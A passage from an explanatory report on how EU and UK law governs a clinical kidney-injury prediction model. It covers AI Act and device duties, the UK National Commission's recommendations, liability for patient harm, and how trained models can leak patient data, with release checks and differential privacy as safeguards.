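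A hospital that builds its own model and uses it in care is the provider under the AI Act, because it puts the system into service for its own use. But the Act's high-risk test for devices depends on outside assessment, which an in-house device doesn't need. The high-risk duties therefore appear not to apply to the hospital's own model, though they would apply if the hospital bought the same model. A model that triages emergency patients would still be high-risk, because the Act lists that use separately.

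This is a strange result, because a small hospital team probably has less experience of testing software than a manufacturer, yet its model gets less scrutiny. The best defence of the rule is that the hospital knows its own patients and can't sell the model to anyone else.

Great Britain's 2002 Regulations contain no comparable list of conditions. The MHRA considers that the Regulations don't apply to a device that a hospital makes and uses only for its own patients.

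### Who owes what

If the company sells the model to both hospitals, the AI Act calls each hospital that uses it a deployer, meaning a body that uses an AI system under its own authority.

| Who | Dublin | Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Company (manufacturer and provider) | Now: clinical evidence, technical file, risk management and post-market surveillance under the MDR. From August 2028: AI Act duties on training data, automatic logs, human oversight and monitoring | Evidence of safety and performance, and post-market surveillance, under the 2002 Regulations; NHS safety standard DCB0129 |
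| Hospital (deployer) | Now: support for staff's AI literacy. From August 2028: follow the instructions, assign trained overseers, check input data, monitor the model, keep logs for at least six months | NHS safety standard DCB0160; duty of care to patients |
| Clinician | Reasonable professional care; professional rules | Reasonable professional care; professional rules |
| Controller of patients' data (usually the hospital) | Lawful basis, impact assessment, security and notices under the EU GDPR | The same under the UK GDPR |

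An employed doctor isn't a deployer, so the AI Act gives her no duties of her own. A GP who runs a practice in her own name might be one. The company that supplies the model normally handles patients' data as the hospital's processor, but it becomes a controller if it keeps the data to improve its product.

The Dublin hospital needs a data protection impact assessment before it runs the model, just as the university needed one before training it. The AI Act separately requires public bodies to assess how some systems affect fundamental rights, but only for the stand-alone uses in Annex III. The kidney model is high-risk because it is a medical device, so the hospital doesn't need this second assessment for it. A public hospital would need both assessments for an emergency triage model.

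Reports of harm also follow separate routes. The hospital tells the company when it spots a problem, and the company investigates. If a patient dies or suffers serious harm, the company reports to the device regulator under the MDR. The AI Act adds a reporting duty only for incidents that breach laws protecting fundamental rights, such as discrimination law.

The hospital can also become a provider. If the Dublin hospital refits the model on its own patients in a way the company's original assessment didn't plan for, and the change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, that is a "substantial modification" and the company's duties pass to the hospital. This gives hospitals a reason not to improve a model that works badly for local patients. The safer course is to ask the company to refit the model and to set a deadline for its response in the contract.

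### Avoiding double work for manufacturers

From August 2028 the company must satisfy both the AI Act and EU device law on risk management, documentation and quality control. Article 2(13) of the AI Act, added by the 2026 amendment, is meant to prevent duplicate work. The Commission may limit a duty in Articles 9 to 15 or 17 to 25 where device law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights equally well or better, as long as overall protection doesn't fall. By 2 August 2027 it must adopt delegated acts specifying the systems, duties and conditions. Parliament or the Council can then object, normally within three months.

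Risk management, technical files and quality systems are the obvious candidates for reduction, because the MDR already requires all three. Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires providers to examine their training data for bias, is a poor candidate because device law has no close equivalent. The Commission can't use this power to reduce hospitals' duties, because those are in Article 26, outside the permitted range.

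For now, manufacturers rely on MDCG 2025-6, a question-and-answer document that the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board published in June 2025. The guidance treats the two laws as complementary and lets a manufacturer keep one technical file and one quality system for both. The kidney model's manufacturer would add information to its existing file on where the training records came from, how the team checked them for bias and what the software logs.

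MDCG 2025-6 also encourages manufacturers to plan changes. A company that expects to refit the model every year should describe the refitting in its first application, along with the performance each new version must reach. A refit within that plan would not count as a substantial modification. The guidance isn't binding, and it predates Article 2(13), so the Commission's guidelines, due by August 2027, will probably replace parts of it.

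### Device rules and NHS standards in the UK

The manufacturer's duties in Great Britain grew in June 2025, when new rules on post-market surveillance took effect. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026), manufacturers must plan how they will monitor a device, investigate and report serious problems, fix them, tell customers and review safety regularly. But Great Britain often checks devices less than the EU does before they are sold, because its older classification rules put much software in Class I, which manufacturers certify themselves. The kidney model might be in that class.

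In England, two NHS standards fill some of this gap. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of health software and DCB0160 to the organisation that installs it. Both organisations must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. For the kidney model, one hazard would be a missing blood result that the software treats as normal. The company would record how the software detects this, and the Leeds trust would record what ward staff should do when it happens.

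The standards work only if people take them seriously. In *The NHS's digital blind spot*, Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) argue that some suppliers treat safety documents as an afterthought, and that GP practices and councils have to judge complex systems without expert support. This is an opinion article and gives no figure for how common these problems are. Its proposed remedy, asking for the safety case before signing the contract, would cost little.

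### The National Commission's 44 recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 as an independent advisory body with no statutory powers. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its main conclusion was that the current rules suit products that stay the same, while AI tools change after approval and perform differently in different hospitals.

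The National Commission into the Regulation of AI proposed that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators share responsibility, each with distinct duties. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that contracts should state which risk controls the seller and the hospital each take on, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden after installation. Health departments would produce a toolbox to help hospitals judge whether they are ready to use a product. The Commission also wants fines for manufacturers that break the rules, and closer oversight of some products that manufacturers now place in Class I themselves.

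Under the proposals in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), patients could expect to be told when AI plays a part in their care, and anyone could look up safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents. The Commission also asked for more regular reporting on how devices perform.

The Commission treats health equity as a critical part of a device's safety and performance. If the kidney model missed more injuries among Black patients, the MHRA could therefore treat the problem as a safety defect, without waiting for a patient to bring a discrimination claim. The Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the Commission, found support for this idea in workshops with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. One of the five principles that came out of the workshops was that AI should not mean worse care for any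 group.

The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Accepting them does not by itself change any legal duty. The response sets out first steps, and some of the recommendations ask for little more than further work.

| Subject | What applies now | What the government has accepted |
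|---|---|---|
| Approval | Assessment before sale, by the manufacturer alone for Class I | Staged authorisation, with close supervision at first; consultation on classification in 2027 |
| Updates | New assessment for significant changes to higher-risk devices | Draft guidance on managing changes, promised by December 2026 |
| Monitoring | Manufacturer's post-market surveillance | Continuous real-world monitoring, which the MHRA will test in phase 3 of its AI Airlock |
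| Patients' knowledge | Data protection notices | An expectation that patients know when AI is used; searchable safety information |
| Shared responsibility | Duty of care; NHS safety standards | Clearer contracts; readiness toolbox |
| Unequal performance | Equality law | Equity as part of device safety |

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's programme for testing regulatory problems on real products. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that Phase 3 and the guidance on updates are the firmest commitments, and that the MHRA is starting Phase 3 immediately. The government has promised only to explore staged authorisation.

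Compensation is the weakest part. Members of the National AI Commission saw unclear liability as "a significant blocker" to adoption, according to its minutes. Yet the recommendation on redress is for the health department to bring organisations together so that patients who receive substandard care have a remedy, without specifying what that remedy should be.

Medical Protection indemnifies doctors, so it has an interest in shifting blame away from them. It welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for faulty AI, but was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendation on product liability law. The criticism seems fair, although the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, was already reviewing that law.

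### Who pays when a patient is harmed

Device law and the AI Act mostly work through regulators, who can restrict a product or fine a company. A patient who wants compensation has to use liability law. The Comité de Bioética de España (2026) warned, in a joint opinion with its Portuguese and Italian counterparts, that the GDPR, the MDR and the AI Act could together leave gaps in enforcement and liability.

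The EU has closed part of the gap with its new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by then. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they took every care. The Directive defines software as a product, which settles a long argument. It also covers defects introduced by updates under the manufacturer's control. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

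The patient must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but the Directive helps in several ways:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, while protecting trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer doesn't disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
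- The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the harm is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence.

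These rules could also apply to a hospital that builds its own model. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital made its own fluid for flushing a donor kidney, and the fluid ruined the organ. The EU's Court of Justice held that the earlier product liability directive applied, even though the hospital was publicly funded and had made the fluid for its own use. A court could well reason the same way about software.

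A hospital that only uses a company's model is outside the Directive. A claim against the hospital depends on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

UK law is less favourable to patients. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes liability without fault, but it applies to "goods", which probably don't include stand-alone software. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, takes this view in a non-binding statement on AI harms. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reads the statement to mean that a scanner with built-in AI might be a product, while a chatbot that a doctor consults might not. The Law Commission expects to consult on changing the definition.

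Most UK claims will therefore be for negligence against the hospital. The *Bolam* test asks whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted as the clinician did, and *Bolitho* adds that their view must withstand logical analysis. Clinicians can fail the test by trusting a tool they don't understand, and in principle by ignoring a good one. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who unreasonably declines to use a system that finds tumours effectively.

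An NHS trust owes patients a duty of care that it can't delegate, so it probably can't avoid liability by blaming the software. If it pays compensation, it can try to recover the money from the supplier through an indemnity in the contract or a statutory claim for contribution. NHS Resolution expects claimants to sue NHS bodies far more often than developers. It advises trusts to record which version of a tool was in use at any time, and why staff followed or overrode its output.

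### One missed kidney injury in Leeds and Dublin

Suppose a 70-year-old woman goes into hospital in 2027 with raised creatinine while taking a drug that strains the kidneys. The model should put her risk at about 20%, and the hospital has set it to alert doctors at 15%. But a faulty update means the software no longer recognises the laboratory's new results format, so it treats her creatinine as normal and puts her risk at about 7%. No alert appears, and the doctor leaves her on the drug. Her kidneys fail, and she needs dialysis for life.

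In Leeds she would sue the trust. The blood result was in her notes, so experts might well agree that no responsible doctor would have relied on the absence of an alert. The trust may also be at fault for installing the update without testing it. She must then show that proper care would probably have saved her kidneys. She receives full compensation if the experts put the chance at 60%, but normally gets nothing if they put it at 40%. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why a court could not instead ask whether the negligence materially contributed to the damage, but that test is available only in some cases.

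If the court decides that the doctor and the trust acted reasonably, the claimant has to pursue the company. The 1987 Act may not help her, because the product is pure software. In negligence, she would have to prove that the company was careless when it wrote or tested the update. English courts can order the company to hand over its test records, but she could not rely on presumptions like those in the Directive.

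In Dublin her claim against the hospital would be much the same, because Irish law also asks whether the doctor fell below the standard of competent colleagues. Her claim against the company would be much stronger. She wouldn't need to prove carelessness, and the model's failure to read a standard blood result looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect. The company could still argue that her kidneys would have failed anyway. It couldn't reduce her compensation by pointing to the doctor's mistake, although it could ask the hospital to contribute. If the company is based in England, she could also sue its EU importer or authorised representative.

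This claim could fail if the software went on the market before the new rules applied. The older Irish law would then probably govern, unless the update changed the product enough to count as a substantial modification.

The case is much harder if the software worked as designed. If 1,000 patients correctly receive a score of 7%, about 70 of them will still have a kidney injury, so one missed injury doesn't prove a defect. The woman would need to show that the model underestimates risk for patients like her, for example because 200 in every 1,000 older women with that score go on to have an injury. In either city, she could ask the court to order the company to disclose its test results. But the company may have only a summary, because the records behind it never left the secure research environment. The Irish court can't penalise the company for withholding evidence the company doesn't hold.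 She would then have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty, and would still have to show that a defect was likely.

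## Can a trained model reveal its patients, and when may it leave a secure environment?

The kidney model was first a file inside a secure research environment, and somebody had to approve its release. That decision is difficult because a model fitted to 200,000 people's records can reveal information about some of them, even if it contains no names or NHS numbers. How much it reveals depends on the type of model, the number of patients and what an outsider already knows.

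### Models that store records

Some models need some or all of their training records to make predictions. A k-nearest-neighbours model scores a new patient by finding, say, the 50 most similar patients on file and reporting how many had a kidney injury, so the saved model must include all 160,000 training records. A support vector machine draws a boundary between patients who had an injury and patients who didn't, and usually stores the records closest to it. Anyone who opens either saved model can read patients' ages, blood results and drugs.

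Tabular foundation models, a newer type, have the same problem. They take rows of patient data as context for each prediction, much as a chatbot takes a prompt, so a hospital using one would need the rows as well as the model.

Decision trees can also reveal patients, though less obviously. A tree sorts patients into groups through a series of yes/no questions and gives the injury rate in each group. If a group contains only one patient, anyone who knows enough about her to answer the questions can learn her outcome.

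### Rebuilding a record from thirty numbers

A logistic regression stores only its parameters, not patient records. But those parameters depend on every patient in the training data, and in extreme conditions an attacker can use them to infer information about those patients.

The computer stops fitting when no change to any parameter would lower the average penalty. At that point, the following equation holds for every input:

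Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ = 0

Here pᵢ is a patient's predicted risk, yᵢ is 1 if the patient had an injury and 0 if not, and xᵢ is the value of the input. For the constant, the equation simplifies to Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0.

Suppose an attacker has the exact parameters and every training record except one. He adds up the terms for the 159,999 patients he knows and gets 0.8 for the constant, 1.6 for decades over 50, 0.8 for raised creatinine and 0.8 for the drug. The missing patient's terms must cancel these totals, so her p − y is −0.8. Because this is negative, she had the kidney injury (y = 1), and the model gave her a 20% risk. Dividing her other terms by −0.8 gives 2 for decades over 50 and 1 for each of the other inputs, so she is 70, had raised creatinine and was taking the drug.

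No real attacker would have all the records but one, but the calculation shows that a short list of numbers can contain a whole medical record. Staff therefore can't assume a model is safe because it is small or because nothing in it looks suspicious. Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* that logistic regression, which hospitals like because it is transparent, can be among the most exposed types of model for this reason.

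### Working out who was in the training data

Membership inference is a much more practical attack. Shokri and colleagues' *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) defined it as determining whether a given record was in a model's training data. It works because models are often slightly more confident about patients they were trained on than about new ones. An attacker trains reference models, some with the target's record and some without, and checks which group's outputs the real model's output resembles more.

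The attacker must already have at least part of the person's record, so what he learns is that the person was in the training data. For the kidney model, this would reveal only that someone had been a hospital patient, but for a model trained only on people receiving cancer immunotherapy, it would reveal that the person has cancer.

A positive result can also be wrong, and how often depends on who the attacker tests. Suppose a test flags 1% of the people who were in the training data and 0.1% of those who weren't:

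| People tested | Members among them | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 200,000 (half) | 2,000 | 200 | 91% |
| 20 million | 200,000 (1%) | 2,000 | 19,800 | 9% |

The same membership test can be convincing when an attacker already suspects that someone was in a small trial, and nearly useless when the attacker runs through the whole population. Reporting only the test's accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members can therefore exaggerate the risk to the public, while describing the risk from a well-informed acquaintance quite accurately.

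### Measurements on clinical models

The best evidence comes from Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*. They used seven clinical datasets, including X-rays, mammograms, heart traces and the records of 201,213 emergency patients. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so they could compare models trained with and without a particular patient. They scored the attack on each patient by its AUC, the chance that a model trained on the patient's record gives a higher confidence score than one that wasn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

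Across all patients, the attacks did little better than guessing, but in every dataset they worked almost perfectly on a small group of patients. The researchers had taken steps to prevent overfitting, so poor training doesn't explain the result. In the emergency records, some patients remained exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

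Larger models exposed far more patients. On a set of 16,523 skin images, attacks on the smallest model reached an AUC of 0.95 or more for no patients. The share was about 1 in 10,000 for a somewhat larger model and 1 in 10 for the largest. The largest model was also far better at diagnosis, so a hospital that chose a smaller one for privacy might miss more cancers.

The exposed patients tended to come from small groups. Among the most vulnerable 1% of the emergency records, Black patients appeared 31% more often than in the whole dataset, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, 126% more often. In the mammogram data, images with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable records as in the whole dataset, although the models predicted only breast density and were never given the cancer findings.

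Knolle and colleagues also attacked two chest X-ray models that anyone can download, using a single public model as a reference and no special hardware. The attacks achieved AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65 over 50,000 images. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the attacks may have partly detected differences between hospitals. A real attacker would also benefit from those differences.

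Pareja Monturiol and colleagues attacked LORIS, a logistic regression with six inputs that predicts whether cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. It runs on a US government website, where anyone can enter values and get a score. From the scores alone, the researchers recovered the model's parameters and identified with high confidence which groups of patients it was trained on. In experiments on similar models, they could detect whether the training data included a group of 35 patients with rare tumours. Averaging many models from repeated cross-validation, a standard way to make a model more stable, made the leak worse.

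This attack identifies groups of patients rather than individuals, and the attacker needs a set of candidate groups. It is still a problem for a small hospital whose patients all have the same disease, because identifying the group identifies everyone in it.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting a patient's record in a model's training data doesn't by itself show a privacy risk, particularly when the records carry no names. It proposes considering how much information the attacker has to supply. An attacker who must enter a patient's full history already knows nearly everything the model could reveal. This is a sensible way to rank risks, but it works less well for models trained only on people with one condition, because knowing that someone was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

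### When a model counts as anonymous

If a model is personal data, the GDPR applies to everyone who controls its use, but it doesn't apply to a model that is anonymous information. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 says that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though they are only numbers, and that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

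A regulator should accept that a model is anonymous only if the controller provides enough evidence that there is an insignificant likelihood, "for any data subject", of someone extracting the training patients' personal data from the model or of its outputs relating to those patients. The regulator considers all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time needed, the available technology and any extra information an attacker could get.

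The EDPB expects the controller to document the ratio of training records to parameters, the steps taken to make identification harder, and the results of any test attacks on the model, including who ran them and how. Passing a test is evidence that the model resists only the attack that was tested. A controller that can't support its claim that a model is anonymous may breach the accountability principle.

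The measurements above make the words "any data subject" very demanding. A model could fail because of a few patients with unusual records, even if attacks on it were no better than guessing on average. A thirty-parameter logistic regression fitted to 160,000 people probably passes, because one ordinary patient barely moves any parameter. A 1.5-million-parameter neural network published on the internet probably fails. The same network might pass if only a few hospital staff could use it, because the EDPB lets regulators expect less resistance to attack from an internal model than from a public one.

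The UK regulator takes a broadly similar view. According to the ICO's guidance on AI, which the Information Commission has inherited, some models contain personal data by design, such as support vector machines and nearest-neighbour models. Others may contain it by accident, if someone can infer the training data from them. The ICO's separate guidance on anonymisation uses a "motivated intruder" test of whether a determined and reasonably competent person could identify someone. The intruder is not normally assumed to have specialist hacking skills, so a model might pass the UK test more easily than the EDPB's. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, criticise the ICO for offering general advice but no practical guidance or tools.

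### EDPS v SRB and the proposed new definition

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the same information can be personal data for one organisation but not another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people who lost money in the collapse of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to Deloitte. The Board could match the codes to names, but Deloitte couldn't. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates EU institutions, found that the Board should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

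The Court held that pseudonymised data aren't automatically personal data for everyone. If a recipient can't identify the people concerned, the data may not be personal data for that recipient. But the Board's duty to inform people applied when it collected their comments, and depended on whether the Board, not Deloitte, could identify them. The Court sent the case back to the lower court to decide the remaining points.

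The judgment came nine months after the EDPB's opinion and carries more authority. It suggests that the kidney model could be personal data for the university, which can compare it with the training records, but anonymous for the Dublin hospital, which can't. The university would still have to tell patients, at least through a public notice, who would receive the model. Publishing the model online would be riskier. The Court has also said that information can become personal when its holder makes it available to others who can identify people, and anyone, including a skilled attacker, can download a public file.

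UK courts aren't bound by the judgment but may take it into account. The ICO had already accepted in its anonymisation guidance that information can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this idea into the GDPR. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could identify them. The proposal is part of a package that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes as intended to cut businesses' compliance costs. This bill is separate from the AI omnibus that became law in July 2026.

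The EU's member states rejected the change in a negotiating position that the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position keeps the GDPR's current definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In the Parliament, members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, which the campaign group noyb analysed in its *Ranking*. In mid-November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned (*Digitaler Omnibus*). The Council and Parliament must agree a text before the law changes, so the existing definition still applies in December 2026.

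The outcome of the dispute matters less for clinical models than it might seem. *EDPS v SRB* will remain the law if the Council's position prevails, so a hospital could still argue that a model is anonymous in its hands. The Commission's sentence about later recipients would change more, because it would let a company treat a model as anonymous even while selling it to customers with the skill to attack it.

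### Patients' rights over a model that is personal data

If the kidney model contains personal data, each controller that holds it needs a lawful basis and, because the data concern health, a condition under Article 9. Publishing the model online would disclose health data, which would be very hard to justify. Sending it to a company outside the UK or the EU would be an international transfer. If someone stole a copy, the controller might have to report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours.

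Patients in the training data would also have rights over the model, including the rights of access and objection. The research exemptions might not help the hospital or the company, because using a model to treat people isn't research. If the company relies on legitimate interests and a patient objects, it must stop using her data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A public hospital can usually refuse to erase data it needs for a public task, but it would still have to consider a patient's objection.

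The work needed to comply with an erasure request depends on the model. Refitting a logistic regression is quick, but the company might need weeks and a lot of money to retrain a large neural network. The ICO accepts in its guidance that erasing someone's data may mean retraining or deleting the model, and says that well-organised developers should be able to manage this. Often nobody could tell which parameters reflect the patient's record, and Article 11 would then excuse the hospital from meeting most requests. Extra information from her wouldn't help, because finding her in the parameters would require the training records, which the hospital doesn't have.

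If the model is anonymous, none of these rights apply to it. A patient who learns that her record helped to train the model can't use the GDPR to have the model withdrawn or to make the hospital tell her anything about it.

### A release request, step by step

Staff in UK secure environments have decades of experience in disclosure control for ordinary results such as tables and graphs. In the 2022 GRAIMATTER project, experts from Dundee and other universities worked with NHS staff and two members of the public to determine how the same process could handle models. Their recommendations, set out in DARE UK's *Green Paper* (2022), are not legally binding, but several environments now follow them.

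Before the project starts, the kidney team tells the environment's staff that it will want to take the model out, and what type of model it plans to use. GRAIMATTER recommends that the controller approve the checks in advance and that committees consider whether data protection law will apply to the finished model. Staff also set aside some records that the team never sees, because testing whether attackers can tell who was in the training data requires records of people who were certainly not in it.

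During training, the team can use SACRO-ML, a free software package by Smith and colleagues that wraps standard modelling software and warns researchers about settings that are likely to expose patients. The secure environment stores its limits on these settings in a file that researchers can read but not change. For decision trees, one limit is the smallest number of patients allowed in a group. Common software allows groups of one by default, which exposes the patient in that group. The package also detects when a researcher changes a setting after training without refitting the model.

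**The cheap checks.** When the team asks for release, staff can rule out many risky models without attacking them. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, adapted three rules from the checking of tables and regressions:

- The training records must outnumber the model's parameters by at least ten.
- Enough patients must share each output that nobody stands out.
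- The model must never be almost completely certain that a patient will or won't have the outcome.

The kidney model passes easily if it is a logistic regression with thirty parameters. A neural network with 1.5 million parameters trained on 160,000 patients fails the first rule and would need closer study.

Preen and Smith tested such rules on tree models. Nearly all the models the rules flagged were vulnerable, but the rules missed some vulnerable models, so they can justify blocking a release but can't show that a model is safe. They also found that a tree model's accuracy was unrelated to its privacy risk. A team fitting trees can therefore often choose safer settings without losing accuracy, unlike the teams that trained the large image models.

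Staff then attack the model with SACRO-ML, which includes a state-of-the-art membership test of the kind Knolle and colleagues used. That test may need 50 to 100 extra models. SACRO-ML also runs a worst-case test, in which the attacker already knows whether certain patients were in the training data and learns what to look for from the model's outputs for them. No real attacker would have that help, so the test gives some protection against better attacks that may appear after the model is released.

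In a third test, the attacker has a patient's record with one value missing, such as whether the patient took the kidney-straining drug, and tries every possible value to see which one makes the model most confident. If this finds the correct value more often for training patients than for others, the model is leaking information about the training patients. If it works equally well for both groups, the attacker is only learning something true about patients in general, which a useful model should provide.

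People still decide whether a model may leave a secure environment. *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* sets out the procedure at the University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre (HIC), which runs one such environment. The research team fills in a triage form, and staff review its contracts, ethics approvals and impact assessment. A specialist then attacks the model with full access to its parameters and writes a report. HIC reserves the right to refuse release. It treats moving a model between two projects inside the environment as a release followed by an import, so a team can't avoid the checks by passing the file to a colleague.

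GRAIMATTER also recommends that environments keep a snapshot of the software that produced the released model, list the model in a public register and charge researchers for the checks. The cost of the checks is an obstacle, and few staff have the skills to do them. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, a study of the operational risks, concluded that checking models was still a specialist activity with many unresolved issues.

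RELEASE-AI, a more recent framework, is meant to make the work more proportionate. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a project into six phases, from design to release, and gives 28 instructions. Each instruction has a responsible role, such as researcher or environment operator, and a priority of Must, Should or Could. The framework also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. An earlier poster by the same project, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), groups models by what they output, so staff only have to decide which group an unfamiliar type belongs to. For models that store records, staff go straight to choosing between anonymising the training data and allowing access only through controlled queries.

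The tiers make sense for the kidney model. It is near the bottom because it uses a general hospital dataset and the customer has no reason to attack it, while a model fitted to 300 people with HIV would be near the top. But the EDPB's test requires the risk to each person to be insignificant, so a model in a low tier could still be personal data even if its total risk is acceptable.

### The EU download rule

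Article 73 of the European Health Data Space Regulation allows only non-personal data to leave an EU secure processing environment. The health data access body must check each download request, and the Regulation doesn't exempt models. If the kidney team refitted its model on Irish records under a permit, the body would have to decide whether the new model was anonymous, presumably by applying the EDPB's test.

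This is stricter than UK practice. An English university could give a named company a model that might be personal data, if the university had a lawful basis, respected confidentiality and signed a suitable contract. Under the EU rule, it seems no contract would be enough. A neural network that can't be shown to be anonymous would have to stay in the processing environment, where doctors couldn't use it to treat patients. Large models trained on rare diseases are the most likely to be restricted by this rule, although they are among those patients most need.

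The Commission must set technical requirements for these environments by 26 March 2027, and could sensibly use them to specify how access bodies should assess models. The Industry Commons Foundation's *White Paper on Advancing Trusted Research Environments for Healthcare AI* reports that existing environments have few tools for managing the secure release of models. Without common requirements, one country could release a model that another would keep inside.

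### Differential privacy

Attack tests can show only that known attacks failed. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that covers future attacks as well. It requires the developer to add random noise during training, so that the finished model would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. Formally, a training method A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set of possible results S:

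P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S]

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. At ε = 0 the record has no effect on the model, so the model would be private but useless. Larger values allow the record more influence and give less privacy.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker's test to flag a particular patient. The left-hand side is then the chance that the test flags her if she was in the training data, and the right-hand side is e^ε times the chance that it flags her if she wasn't. So the test can't flag members more than e^ε times as often as non-members, however clever it is. For a test that flags 0.1% of non-members, the limits are:

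| ε | Most members it can flag | Most flags that can be right if half the people tested are members | The same if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2.3 | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| 8 | Nearly all | 99.9% | 91% |

The result in the earlier example, where a test flagged 1% of members, would therefore be impossible against a model with ε below 2.3. At ε = 8 the formula guarantees almost no protection, though real attacks may be far less successful than the limit allows. Many practical methods use a looser version that adds a tiny probability δ (delta) to the right-hand side.

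Developers can check the limit by experiment. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) did this with 1,014 records on the health of pregnant women. It ran the model 4,000 times, each time with a random half of the records as context, and compared the attack's success on each record with the theoretical maximum. If the attack's success on any record clearly exceeds the maximum, the guarantee has been wrongly implemented or covers the wrong thing.

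Knolle and colleagues found that some patients were more exposed than a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 1 seemed to allow, because it protected single records and those patients had several. Someone with four hospital stays in the data gets a guarantee of only 4ε. The researchers concluded that developers need to protect whole patients, which requires more noise.

The main objection to adding noise is that it makes models less accurate. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues say that enough noise for a meaningful guarantee often harms performance, and that there is no agreement on what ε should be. Knolle and colleagues are more optimistic and cite recent work that achieved strong guarantees with little loss of accuracy. Both can be right, because the noise needed to hide one person matters less as the number of people grows. A simple model fitted to 160,000 patients would probably remain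 useful at ε = 1, while a model fitted to 300 might not. Noise can also reduce accuracy more for small subgroups than for large ones, which matters under discrimination law.

### Queries or contracts

If the staff of a secure environment doubt that a model is safe to release, they could keep the file inside and let outsiders query it. Dementias Platform UK, which hosts research data on dementia, says in *Safeguarding Patient Privacy in AI Development* that it is working on ways to query models inside its environment. This suits models that store records, and researchers elsewhere can still check how well a model performs on their own patients.

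Letting people query a model without releasing it protects simple models poorly. In a logistic regression, ln(p / (1 − p)) equals z, the total that the model converts into the probability p. If a 70-year-old with raised creatinine scores 20% when taking a drug and 10% when not, z is −1.4 with the drug and −2.2 without it, so the drug's weight is 0.8. An attacker can find all the parameters of a thirty-parameter model with thirty well-chosen queries. LORIS leaked in much the same way. Rounding the answers, or giving only "high risk" or "low risk", makes this harder.

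Limiting the number of questions users can put to a model helps less than it seems to. Knolle and colleagues' attack needs only one question about the target, so a limit would stop someone from checking a million people but not from checking a neighbour. GRAIMATTER recommends that an outside party test any such limits. Keeping the model in a secure environment also makes it hard to use in care, because a ward needs an answer in seconds and these environments are deliberately cut off from the internet. Some organisation would have to run a separate service, and it would hold the model anyway.

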